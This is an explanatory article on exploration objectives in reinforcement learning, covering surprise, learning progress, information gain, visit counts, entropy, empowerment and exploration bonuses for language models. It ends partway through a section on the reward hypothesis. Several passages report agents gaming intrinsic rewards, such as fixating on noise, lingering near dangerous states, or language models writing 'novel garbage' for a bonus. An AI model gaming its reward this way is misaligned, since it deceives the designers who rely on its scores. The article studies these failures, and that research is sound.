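# Exploration objectives for AI: writing them as loss functions, and whether humans must keep setting the goals

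## What it means to give a machine an exploration objective

An exploration objective is a rule that a learning machine uses to rank things it has not yet tried. The rule is usually a formula that scores what the machine has just done or might do next, and training changes the machine's behaviour to improve the score. Designers need such rules when nobody can supply the right answers in advance, as with a robot in an unfamiliar building or a program that searches for new materials.

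Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto define it as learning "how to map situations to actions" to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions are good, so it has to find out by trying them and observing what follows. An action may also change the next situation and, through it, all later rewards.

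### Agent, environment, reward and loss

The agent is whatever learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. Take an imaginary laboratory robot that moves around a room and chooses, again and again, which of four stations to visit:

- The predictable machine does exactly the same thing every time the robot presses its button, and the robot already knows what that is.
- The learnable machine follows a pattern that the robot does not yet know but could work out from enough trials.
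- The random display shows one random image after another. No amount of watching makes the next image easier to predict.
- The mixing bench holds chemicals that nobody has combined before. Some of the untested mixtures might destroy the equipment, the robot included.

The agent here is the program that picks the robot's next move. The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, in this case where the robot is and what the machines are doing. The agent takes an action in each state, and the environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for which action to take in each state. Researchers usually assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and they call the resulting model a Markov decision process.

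A reward function scores each step. The agent's objective is the sum of those scores over time, which it is built to maximise. Sutton and Barto therefore distinguish reward from value, the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. For example, a corridor may give a robot no reward but still have a high value because it leads to a station that gives a large reward.

Elsewhere in machine learning, designers more often write the objective as a loss function, a number to be made small, such as the average error of a model's predictions. The two conventions describe the same task. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that an agent can expect when it follows policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, and define the loss as its negative:

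$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\right],\qquad L(\pi)=-J(\pi).$$

A policy with a higher $J$ than another has a lower $L$, so the policy that maximises $J$ also minimises $L$. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, says to "just flip the sign on the objective". Exploration can therefore be written as a loss function if and only if some single number captures it.

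The two settings differ in where the data come from. Someone who trains a program to recognise photographs has the labelled photographs before training begins, and can compute the loss of any version of the program on all of them. The robot's data depend on where it goes. If its policy never takes it to the learnable machine, it collects no data about that machine, and nothing in the data it does collect shows that anything is missing.

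Minimising the loss is also different from getting what one wanted, even in ordinary machine learning. *Optimization and Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimisation and of deep learning "fundamentally different" because the optimiser reduces error on the training examples, while the people who run it care about examples the model has never seen. The chapter plots the true error, which is lowest at about 1.1 on the horizontal axis, and the error measured on a limited sample, which is lowest near 1.0. A flawless optimiser working from the sample therefore settles at the wrong point. Sample error is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. It is a fairly good proxy because statisticians understand how it goes wrong, but there is no comparable theory for proxies for "worth exploring".

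### Exploring and exploiting

Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020) open *Exploration*, their review of machine and human behaviour, with a wildlife photographer who enters a rainforest for the first time and finds a tolerable hideout. She can stay and photograph whatever passes, or walk on to look for a better spot, which takes time and may leave her worse off. Staying is exploitation, which means acting on what she already knows, while walking on is exploration, which means acting to find something out.

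An agent has to both explore and exploit, because if it only exploits, it keeps the first decent option it finds, and if it only explores, it never uses what it has found. Sutton and Barto report that mathematicians have worked on balancing the two for decades without resolving the problem. They add that the problem does not arise in supervised learning, at least in its purest form. There, a program learns from labelled examples that it does not choose.

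The simplest way to explore is at random. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, the agent usually takes the best action it knows but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. This works badly when the interesting places are far away. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that the time a randomly wandering agent needs to reach them can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. At the time, nearly all the standard algorithms in practical use still relied on such simple randomness.

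In the alternative, which Fox and colleagues call directed exploration, the agent keeps a record of what it has done and learned, and favours the options it is least certain about. Only this kind of exploration has an objective in the full sense, because the agent needs a measure of what is worth finding out, such as how rarely it has visited a place or how badly it predicted the result.

An action is exploratory if it helps to get information, even if the information comes later. A photographer who climbs down a tree to see another part of the forest is exploring, although she learns nothing from the descent itself. Exploration need not be random, and some exploration algorithms contain no randomness. People also often pick the worse option for reasons unrelated to curiosity, so a departure from the best-known action is not necessarily exploration. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment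 in which participants chose repeatedly between two options, sometimes seeing only the result of their own choice and sometimes seeing both results. When they could see both, they had nothing to gain by exploring. Comparing the two conditions showed that most of the apparently worse choices came from imprecise learning.

### Exploration as a means and exploration as the whole task

Usually exploration serves some other task. The designer keeps the task's own reward and adds a bonus to it:

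$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}}.$$

The second term is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own learning or history, regardless of any external success. The designer chooses the weight $\beta$, which sets how much task reward the agent should give up for a unit of exploration. If the laboratory rewarded its robot for completed chemical tests, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar stations might lead it to a quicker way of doing them. The task also makes the bonus easy to evaluate, because anyone can run the robot again without the bonus and compare the number of completed tests.

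Jin and colleagues studied what happens when the task is taken away. Their agent works in two phases. During the first it moves through the environment for a number of episodes, each of fixed length, and receives no reward from outside. In the second it may no longer act. Someone hands it a reward function, and it must compute a good policy from its records alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) uses the same two phases and states the standard that the agent has to meet. With high probability, and for every reward function $r$ in the permitted set, the policy $\pi$ that it returns must satisfy

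$$V^{*}(s_1;r)-V^{\pi}(s_1;r)\le\epsilon,$$

where $V^{*}$ is the best total reward that any policy could expect from the starting state $s_1$, and $V^{\pi}$ is what the returned policy can expect. In other words, the records must be good enough to serve almost any later wish to within a small error $\epsilon$.

To gather such records, Jin and colleagues use an algorithm that makes up a reward for each state and time step, worth 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. It runs an existing learning algorithm on each reward until it has policies that reach that state reasonably often. After doing this for every state, it plays the collected policies at random, tries all the actions in the states they lead to, and stores what happens.

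This is useful because people seldom get a reward function right the first time. They adjust it repeatedly after watching the behaviour, and with one good set of records they don't have to collect new data for each attempt. However, Jin and colleagues proved that collecting such general data takes more episodes than learning for a single known reward, by a factor equal to the number of states. With a thousand states, that is roughly a thousand times the experience, ignoring constants.

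Two of the proof's assumptions would not hold in a laboratory. The first is that every episode ends after a fixed number of steps and the next starts afresh, so a wrecked mixing bench would be restored by the next episode. In a laboratory it would stay wrecked, which makes it an example of what researchers call a trap, a state from which an agent cannot recover. The second is that the proof can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, such as one in the paper's toy example with odds of one in a million. This is sound when every reward lies between 0 and 1, as it does in the paper, because such a rare state can hardly change the total reward. The same reasoning does not cover a rare explosion whose harm has no such limit.

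"Reward-free" is a slightly misleading name, since the agent still has the objective of covering every state it can reach with reasonable probability. It just isn't scored on any outside task while it explores, so if coverage is a poor proxy for what somebody needed to know, the exploration phase won't reveal that.

### Four things a person may set

Writers use the word "goal" loosely. For Sutton and Barto, the reward signal defines the goal of the whole problem. In everyday speech, a goal may be the next thing to do or the reason for doing anything. A person who builds or runs an exploring system can set four separate things.

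| | Meaning | For the laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the people who run the system want from its exploration, whether or not a formula captures it | Useful knowledge of the machines and the chemicals |
| Objective | The quantity the system is built to maximise or minimise | A score for each visit, based on what the robot learned there |
| Goals | Particular targets during a run, such as a state to reach or a question to answer | Find out what the learnable machine does on its third setting |
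| Limits | Actions the system may not take, whatever they would score | No untested mixture without a chemist's approval |

The question "Who sets the goals?" then has four answers, one each for the purpose, the objective, the goals and the limits, and they can differ within one system. In reward-free exploration, the purpose comes from whoever supplies the reward functions later. Jin and colleagues wrote the objective, and the algorithm generated the goals, one for every state and time step, without a person picking any of them. The only limit was the list of actions available in the environment. One could reasonably say either that humans set this system's goals or that the machine did. Some other systems write their own objectives, under a further rule called a meta-objective.

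A limit rules out an action regardless of its score, whereas a penalty is part of the objective and can be outweighed. If the laboratory only subtracts points for broken equipment, a robot will still make a mixture that might break some, as long as it expects to learn enough to make up for the lost points.

People who send a colleague into a laboratory rarely spell out limits, because the colleague already knows most of them. Fox and colleagues regard this use of prior knowledge as the main difference between human and machine exploration. They cite an experiment in which people learned a computer game much faster than a learning algorithm did. When the experimenters disguised familiar objects, such as ladders and demons, people learned substantially less well, while the algorithm's learning hardly changed because it had no prior knowledge of those objects. That algorithm learned from scratch,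 and a system trained on human writing starts with far more knowledge. Still, if a particular robot lacks knowledge about unlabelled chemicals, someone has to either set a limit or leave it to find out.

The laboratory example raises three questions. The first is whether a formula could score the robot's options so that it chooses the learnable machine over the random display, and how much of "useful knowledge" any such formula would leave out. The second is who must write the formula. A person might have to supply the purpose, the objective and each goal, or only some of these, and the reason might be logical necessity, the limits of present systems, or the fact that people have to live with the results. The third is how much autonomy the system should have in acting on its objective, meaning which decisions it may make without a person's approval. Even with a good formula written by the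 right people, the robot must still either decide for itself what to do at the mixing bench or ask a person.

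## Formulas that reward surprise, learning, coverage and influence

Most exploration objectives in use reward one of six things: prediction error, learning progress, information gain, rarely visited states, an even spread over states, or influence over what happens next. All six can serve as intrinsic rewards, but with each one an agent can, in some situations, score highly while finding out little. The laboratory robot's four stations can produce most of these failures.

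### Prediction error and the noisy display

An agent that maximises prediction error keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the next observation, and earns more the worse the prediction turns out to be. The standard measure is surprise:

$$r_t=-\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $p$ is the probability its model gave to what came next. The reward is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1 gives 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. As the model's predictions improve in one place, the reward there falls and the agent moves on to places it cannot yet predict.

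Suppose that the random display shows one of 8 equally likely images. A perfect model of the display still gives each image a probability of only 1/8, so every look yields 3 bits and 100 looks yield 300 bits. Suppose that the learnable machine also starts at 3 bits, and that the surprise halves with each visit as the robot works out the pattern. However many visits the robot makes, its total stays below

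$$3+1.5+0.75+0.375+\dots=6\text{ bits}.$$

An agent that maximises prediction error therefore stays at the display, where it has nothing to learn. Changing how much the agent discounts future rewards does not help, because no visit to the machine gives a larger reward than a visit to the display.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces it to work from 1991 and still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. The problem can also arise without randomness. A perfectly regular machine looks just as unpredictable as static if the agent's model is too simple or the agent cannot see a relevant part of the situation.

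### Playing games without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested how much agents could achieve with prediction error as their only reward. They used 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. The agents never received the game score. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score highly when its only reward is one point for every moment it stays alive.

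The agents predicted a compressed summary of the next image, $\phi(x_{t+1})$, and their reward was the squared distance between the prediction and the actual summary. Predicting every pixel had worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when the summary was trained to keep whatever the agent's own actions affect, and in 70% when it came from a neural network with fixed random weights. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

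A curious agent can earn points in Breakout because each brick it removes leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, while losing brings back the opening screen, which it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at using new sights to guide players through the task. If so, the result may not carry over to environments that nobody designed to be interesting. A random player is also a low standard for comparison, and the curious agent did worse than one in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

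The experimenters had not noticed a noisy-TV effect in these games, so they set up a test to produce one. In a maze of nine rooms, the only task reward was a single point in the last room. An agent with that reward alone never found the room, while an agent with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in some runs the agent still reached the goal consistently after long training.

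### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. They listed four reasons why a prediction may be wrong, of which only the first is a reason to explore: the agent has too little experience of similar situations, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training failed to find the best version of the model.

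Random network distillation, or RND, removes randomness and inadequate models as sources of error by setting a question that has a fixed, learnable answer. It uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, trains on the images that the agent has seen and tries to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the remaining error:

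$$r(x)=\lVert \hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The numbers have no meaning in themselves, but the same image always produces the same numbers, so a large error mostly shows that the predictor has been trained on few images like this one. As the robot kept seeing the 8 images on the laboratory's display, the error for each would shrink until the display gave almost no reward. Television static never repeats exactly, so the result there would depend on whether the predictor responds similarly to different patterns of static.

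The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards, and a random agent leaves the first room only once every few million steps. Burda and colleagues trained one agent with a standard learning algorithm and no bonus, one with the RND bonus, and one with an ordinary prediction-error bonus. The two bonuses differed only in what the predictor had to predict. The game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The scores below are averages at the end of training, which lasted about 2 billion frames in most experiments.

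| | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND bonus | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Ordinary prediction-error bonus | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the ordinary bonus was worse than no bonus. The agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the randomly repeated actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across, so the prediction error there never went away, and the boundary acted as an unintended noisy television.

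The RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished it. The last room is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut even though opening them gives an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that lost reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that needs coordinated decisions over a long time.

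The experimenters also noticed that once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous things. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked in and out between laser gates. Such moments are difficult to reach, so they are probably rare in the agent's experience and keep their high bonus. The experimenters had also deliberately let the exploration reward continue after "game over", because an agent that loses all future reward when it dies may become too cautious. This led the agent to find more rooms. Continuing the reward makes sense in a game that restarts, but in the laboratory the same bonus could draw the robot to the mixing bench, where it may be impossible to undo an accident.

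### Learning progress and information gain

Another way to deal with noise is to reward improvement instead of error. If $e_k$ is the average surprise that the agent's model would give before visit $k$, and $e_{k+1}$ is the average after the agent has learned from that visit, then learning progress is

$$r_k=e_k-e_{k+1}.$$

The robot now earns a reward of 1.5 bits for its first visit to the learnable machine, 0.75 for the second and 0.375 for the third. It earns nothing from the display once it knows that the images are random and equally likely, because the robot's average surprise stays at 3 bits. When the rewards from many visits to a station are added up, the middle terms cancel, so the total is the initial surprise minus the final surprise.

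The robot gets a small reward even from the display until it learns that the images are equally likely. Suppose it starts out believing that one image has a probability of 1/2 and the other seven have 1/14 each. Its average surprise is then about 3.46 bits, which falls to 3 as it learns the true frequencies. The total reward from the display is the difference, 0.46 bits. This reward is for real learning, and it is still smaller than the reward from the learnable machine.

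Rewarding learning progress can therefore send the robot to the learnable machine, but it has weaknesses. The robot has to compare its old and new models on the same data, or a run of lucky predictions will look like progress. Burda and colleagues avoided such measures because they tend to take a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale. If a machine's pattern only becomes clear after 50 trials, the first 49 may give no reward, and the robot will leave. A pattern too complicated for the robot's model also gives no reward, just as noise does.

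Information gain measures learning through the agent's beliefs. The agent gives a probability to each possible rule $\theta$ by which its surroundings might work, and updates these probabilities after every observation. The reward is the distance from the old beliefs to the new ones, in a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$r=\sum_\theta p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)} .$$

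On average, this equals the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the rules. If 8 rules are equally likely for the learnable machine and one trial identifies the right one, the reward is 3 bits for that trial and zero for later ones. If the robot already knows that the display is random, a new image doesn't change its beliefs, so the reward for looking is 0 bits even though the image is 3 bits surprising.

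Computing these beliefs exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates them by giving every weight in the agent's model an average value and a spread, and it rewards the agent more the further these shift after an observation. On simulated control tasks with very few rewards, such as driving a toy car out of a valley, simple random exploration almost never reached the goal, while VIME did significantly better. The paper also shows that, under an ideal approximation, rewarding an agent for compressing its history better is equivalent to using the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. Choosing one version over the other made no significant difference in the experiments, so information gain and learning progress are closely related in practice.

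The choice of distance between old and new beliefs matters, though. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that does not know the values of four binary digits, which leaves 16 equally likely possibilities. It can see all four digits at once, or see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Information gain correctly favors the first option, with a reward of 4 bits compared with 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 probabilities after each observation, seeing all four digits at once earns 1.875. Seeing one digit earns 1, because half the possibilities drop to zero and the other half double in probability, so seeing three in sequence earns 3. The agent therefore picks the option that leaves it knowing less, because its beliefs change more often.

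Even the correct version gives every bit of information the same reward, so it can reward learning a machine's serial number as much as learning how the machine works.

### Visit counts and an even spread

Coverage formulas ignore what the agent predicts or believes and look only at where it has been. If $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, common bonuses are

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{n(s)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}} .$$

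A count-based bonus rewards the agent most for going to the places it has visited least, and it shrinks everywhere as the visit counts rise. Novelty search, a similar method from evolutionary computing, scores a result by its distance from earlier results.

Counting stops working when the agent almost never sees the same thing twice. Houthooft and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot whose situation and action together take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each number into only ten ranges would require a table of $10^{26}$ counts. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count to replace such a table. The agent keeps a model of how likely each observation is and checks how much that probability rises when it sees the observation once more. The smaller the rise, the more often the agent has, in effect, already seen that observation or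 ones like it. The paper links this quantity to information gain and learning progress, and describes counting and intrinsic motivation as "two sides of the same coin".

The link fails for the noisy display. Suppose the robot counts each image as a separate state and uses the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus. After 100 looks at the display, it has seen each of the 8 images 12 or 13 times, and the bonuses add up to about 46. The bonuses for 100 visits to the predictable machine, which always looks the same, add up to about 19. The display gives a larger total bonus because it spreads the same number of visits over more states.

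A designer can also reward the spread of visits as a whole. If $d(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$, the entropy of the visited states is

$$H(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s).$$

Entropy is zero if the agent stays in one state and highest if it visits every state equally often. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) describes an algorithm for maximising it. The algorithm starts with a collection containing any single policy and estimates how often the collection visits each state. It then gives each state a reward equal to the derivative of the entropy, which is larger for rarely visited states, and finds a policy that does well on those rewards. It adds this policy to the collection with a small weight, estimates the visits again and repeats. Each state's reward therefore changes as the collection grows, and some coverage objectives provably cannot be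 written as a fixed reward function.

The entropy score depends on what counts as a state. If each of the display's 8 images and each of the other three stations counts as one state, a robot that divides its time equally among the four stations scores 2.75 bits. Standing at the display all day scores 3 bits. The best possible score, about 3.46 bits, requires the robot to spend 73% of its time at the display. Viteri and colleagues prove a stricter version of this failure in a world with three states, where every policy that maximises entropy goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. A designer can remove the problem by telling the robot to treat all the images as the same state, but the designer must then decide in advance that the images don't matter.

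### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the formula for a single action $a$ in state $x$ with next state $x'$, written here as a sum:

$$C(x)=\max_{p(a\mid x)}\ \sum_a p(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(x'\mid x,a)}{p(x'\mid x)} .$$

The fraction compares how likely the next state is when the action is known with how likely it is when the action is unknown. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions at random. In information theory, this quantity is the capacity of a channel from the agent's actions to its later observations. A robot with four buttons that reliably produce four different results can send one of four messages through this channel, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons produce the same result, its empowerment is 0.

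The original definition covered a sequence of actions all chosen in advance and counted only the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that lets the agent adjust each action to what it has just observed and counts every state along the way. This version never gives a smaller value than the original, because it also allows plans fixed in advance.

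An agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to watch the noisy display, since its actions don't affect the images. It seeks states that keep its options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare this with owning a corkscrew, which most people would choose to have even with no bottle to open. They also point out that zero empowerment amounts to death, so the agent tries to avoid it. If the robot knew the mixing bench could destroy it, it would therefore stay away from the bench, whereas the RND bonus might draw it there.

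However, empowerment is a poor guide for exploration. Salge and colleagues write that it was never designed for that, and that its purpose is to pick out good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond. For example, a panel with 8 switches, each of which lights its own lamp, keeps giving a robot 3 bits of empowerment even after the robot has learned everything about the panel.

### Comparing the formulas

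In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared three of these quantities on the same behaviour. They recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five agents in Minecraft. The agents included the RND agent, another curious agent, one that acted at random and one that did nothing. The researchers shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness to count how often each image and each transition occurred. For each agent and game, they calculated the information gained, the empowerment used and the entropy of the images seen. They then correlated these values with the game score and with similarity to human players, defined as the share of distinct images that both the agent and the humans had seen. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together perfectly.

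| | Correlation with game score | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of images seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Game score | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human behaviour than the game score did. They also correlated with each other at 0.95, so an agent trained on one might behave much like an agent trained on the other. But the table covers 26 combinations of agent and game, and most of the agents were trained on other objectives. A quantity that correlates with good behaviour in recordings may stop doing so when an agent maximises it.

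In Minecraft, for example, the random agent had the highest entropy, 16.2 against 14.8 for the purely curious RND agent, and also the highest information gain. Matusch and colleagues think this is because moving the camera at random produces many different images. Information gain, as they measured it, rose with every new transition between images, so random camera movements counted as learning. Empowerment had a similar problem in Breakout, where nearly every action moves the paddle and the random agent had the highest empowerment.

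Viteri and colleagues constructed one small world in which three kinds of formula fail. It contains an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display stays off. In play mode, it never gets that answer, but the display stays on and shows digits and random colours when the agent presses buttons, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

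Inspection is strictly better for finding things out. An agent that has inspected can work out what the display would have shown, but an agent that has played cannot recover the missing answer, since an alarm that has been silent so far might still ring. Yet the policies that maximise a count bonus over 64 steps or more all skip the inspection, as do those that maximise empowerment and those that maximise discounted surprise, however patient the agent. Maximising information gain over any finite number of steps leads the agent to inspect. Information gain fails to separate the two modes only if rewards are summed for ever without discounting, because an agent that waits for ever eventually gains the same 2 bits on average.

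These proofs assume agents that maximise their objectives perfectly, so they show what the formulas reward but not how often a trained agent would make the same error. Viteri and colleagues also propose an alternative that scores a policy by how well its records could replace the experience any other policy would have collected. No algorithm can calculate this score in general. A simplified version beat a standard belief-based reward in 18 of 22 small worlds, but the researchers had seen these cases before they settled on the controls. In an earlier test with criteria fixed in advance, their approach never won.

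### Exploration bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have been adding these formulas to the training of language models. Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that usually only the final answer earns a reward, not the steps towards it. Training can also only reinforce solutions that the model writes, so the model doesn't learn methods it never tries.

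The older formulas don't transfer easily. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), plain counting cannot cope with so many possible texts, and RND needs extra networks that complicate large-scale training. In *Count Counts* (2025), a trained network estimates the visit counts. In *CDE* (2025), the bonus is the model's surprise at its own answer, averaged over the $T$ word-pieces $o_1,\dots,o_T$ that it wrote in reply to a question $q$:

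$$B=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q).$$

Nonsense is also surprising, so it can earn the bonus. The method limits this problem by capping the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for the answer itself.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested an RND bonus on three small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, over each whole solution at three depths of the network. They then trained small predictors to reproduce the outputs of fixed random networks given the same averages. The bonus was the prediction error, so it measured how unfamiliar the activations for a solution were. They gave it only to correct solutions, because giving it to all solutions let the model increase its reward by writing "novel garbage".

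In one arm of the experiment, the researchers added the bonus directly to the reward of a standard training method. In another, they split the work between two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. After the explorer trained with the bonus, they discarded every solution that was wrong, too long or stuck in a loop, and kept the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 per round. The student learned from these solutions and then trained on correctness alone, without the bonus. In the multi-round version, each new student became the starting point for the next explorers. The table gives the average results of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on five sets of mathematics problems.

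| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Standard method | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Standard method plus bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Standard method, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorer, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly made the model's wording and answers more varied but its mathematics slightly worse. Punjwani and Goldblum note that a model can reword the same solution, which raises some measures of variety without helping it solve more problems. This is the same difficulty as the noisy display, except that the model produces the noise itself. The model trained with the direct bonus also scored modestly below the original, untrained version on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions.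 The researchers attribute this to the reward, which checks only mathematics and so cannot detect or repair damage to other abilities.

Using the same bonus with a separate explorer coincided with a clear gain for an equal training budget. Most of the protection came from the filter and the final round of ordinary training, since removing either one made the model score slightly below the standard method on one of the mathematics tests. These were short runs on small models, so the effect sizes may not hold for larger ones.

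A second experiment, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), trained a model to answer questions by searching for paragraphs of text. The main version earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A variant could earn a further 0.1 points for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. The variant could solve four problems that the model could not solve before this training, but could no longer solve three that it previously could, a net gain of one. The version without the bonus gained more. The bonus probably had little to add because the model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem before this training. With so few problems, the comparison is weak evidence against such bonuses in general, but it shows that they can be unnecessary.

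*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes observations that add nothing to what the agent has already seen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reverses RND by counting a high error against an answer, to keep a language model close to familiar kinds of output when a flawed scoring rule might reward strange ones. The error measures only how unfamiliar something is, so the designer has to decide whether the system should seek it out or avoid it.

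## What a formula cannot say, and what it says wrongly

The designer of an exploration objective may know exactly what she wants but find that no ordinary reward expresses it, or she may write a well-defined reward that measures the wrong thing.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why it matters. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and the reward hypothesis is true, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

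Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what can determine the reward. The standard kind of reward, which researchers call a Markov reward, depends only on the agent's latest step, so the same action in the same state, with the same result, always earns the same amount. We can call this a "fixed reward".

A small example shows what a fixed reward cannot do. Suppose that the laboratory robot starts at a hub, A, and can go to station B or station C. After each visit it must return to A. The designer wants it to visit B and C equally often. Let a round trip to B earn $r_B$ in total and a round trip to C earn $r_C$. If the robot makes $N$ trips and $n$ of them are to B, it earns

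$$n\,r_B+(N-n)\,r_C = N\,r_C+n\,(r_B-r_C).$$

If $r_B$ and $r_C$ differ, the robot earns most by always going to the place with the larger reward. If they are equal, the total doesn't depend on $n$, so every policy earns the same, including one that never visits C. No choice of $r_B$ and $r_C$ therefore makes the even split the only best policy. Discounting later trips doesn't help, because each trip still adds its own amount.

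The entropy of visited states does express the aim. The robot spends half its time at A. If it chooses B with probability $p$, it spends a share $p/2$ of its time at B and $(1-p)/2$ at C, so the entropy is

$$H=\tfrac12\log_2 2+\tfrac{p}{2}\log_2\frac{2}{p}+\tfrac{1-p}{2}\log_2\frac{2}{1-p}.$$

This entropy is 1 bit if the robot always goes to B, about 1.41 bits if it goes there three times out of four, and 1.5 bits at an even split, which is the only maximum. So the even split has a loss function, the negative of this entropy. But it has no fixed reward for each step, because the value of going to B depends on how often the robot goes there.

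*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) states the general version. For any fixed reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises. For some objectives that depend on the whole pattern of visits, including entropy, every best policy randomises, so no fixed reward has the same set of best policies.

### Other tasks that no fixed reward expresses

The even split requires a robot that randomises or remembers. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found similar gaps even for policies that do neither. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward alone. The designer may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. For each kind of description, they proved that there are tasks no fixed reward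 can express.

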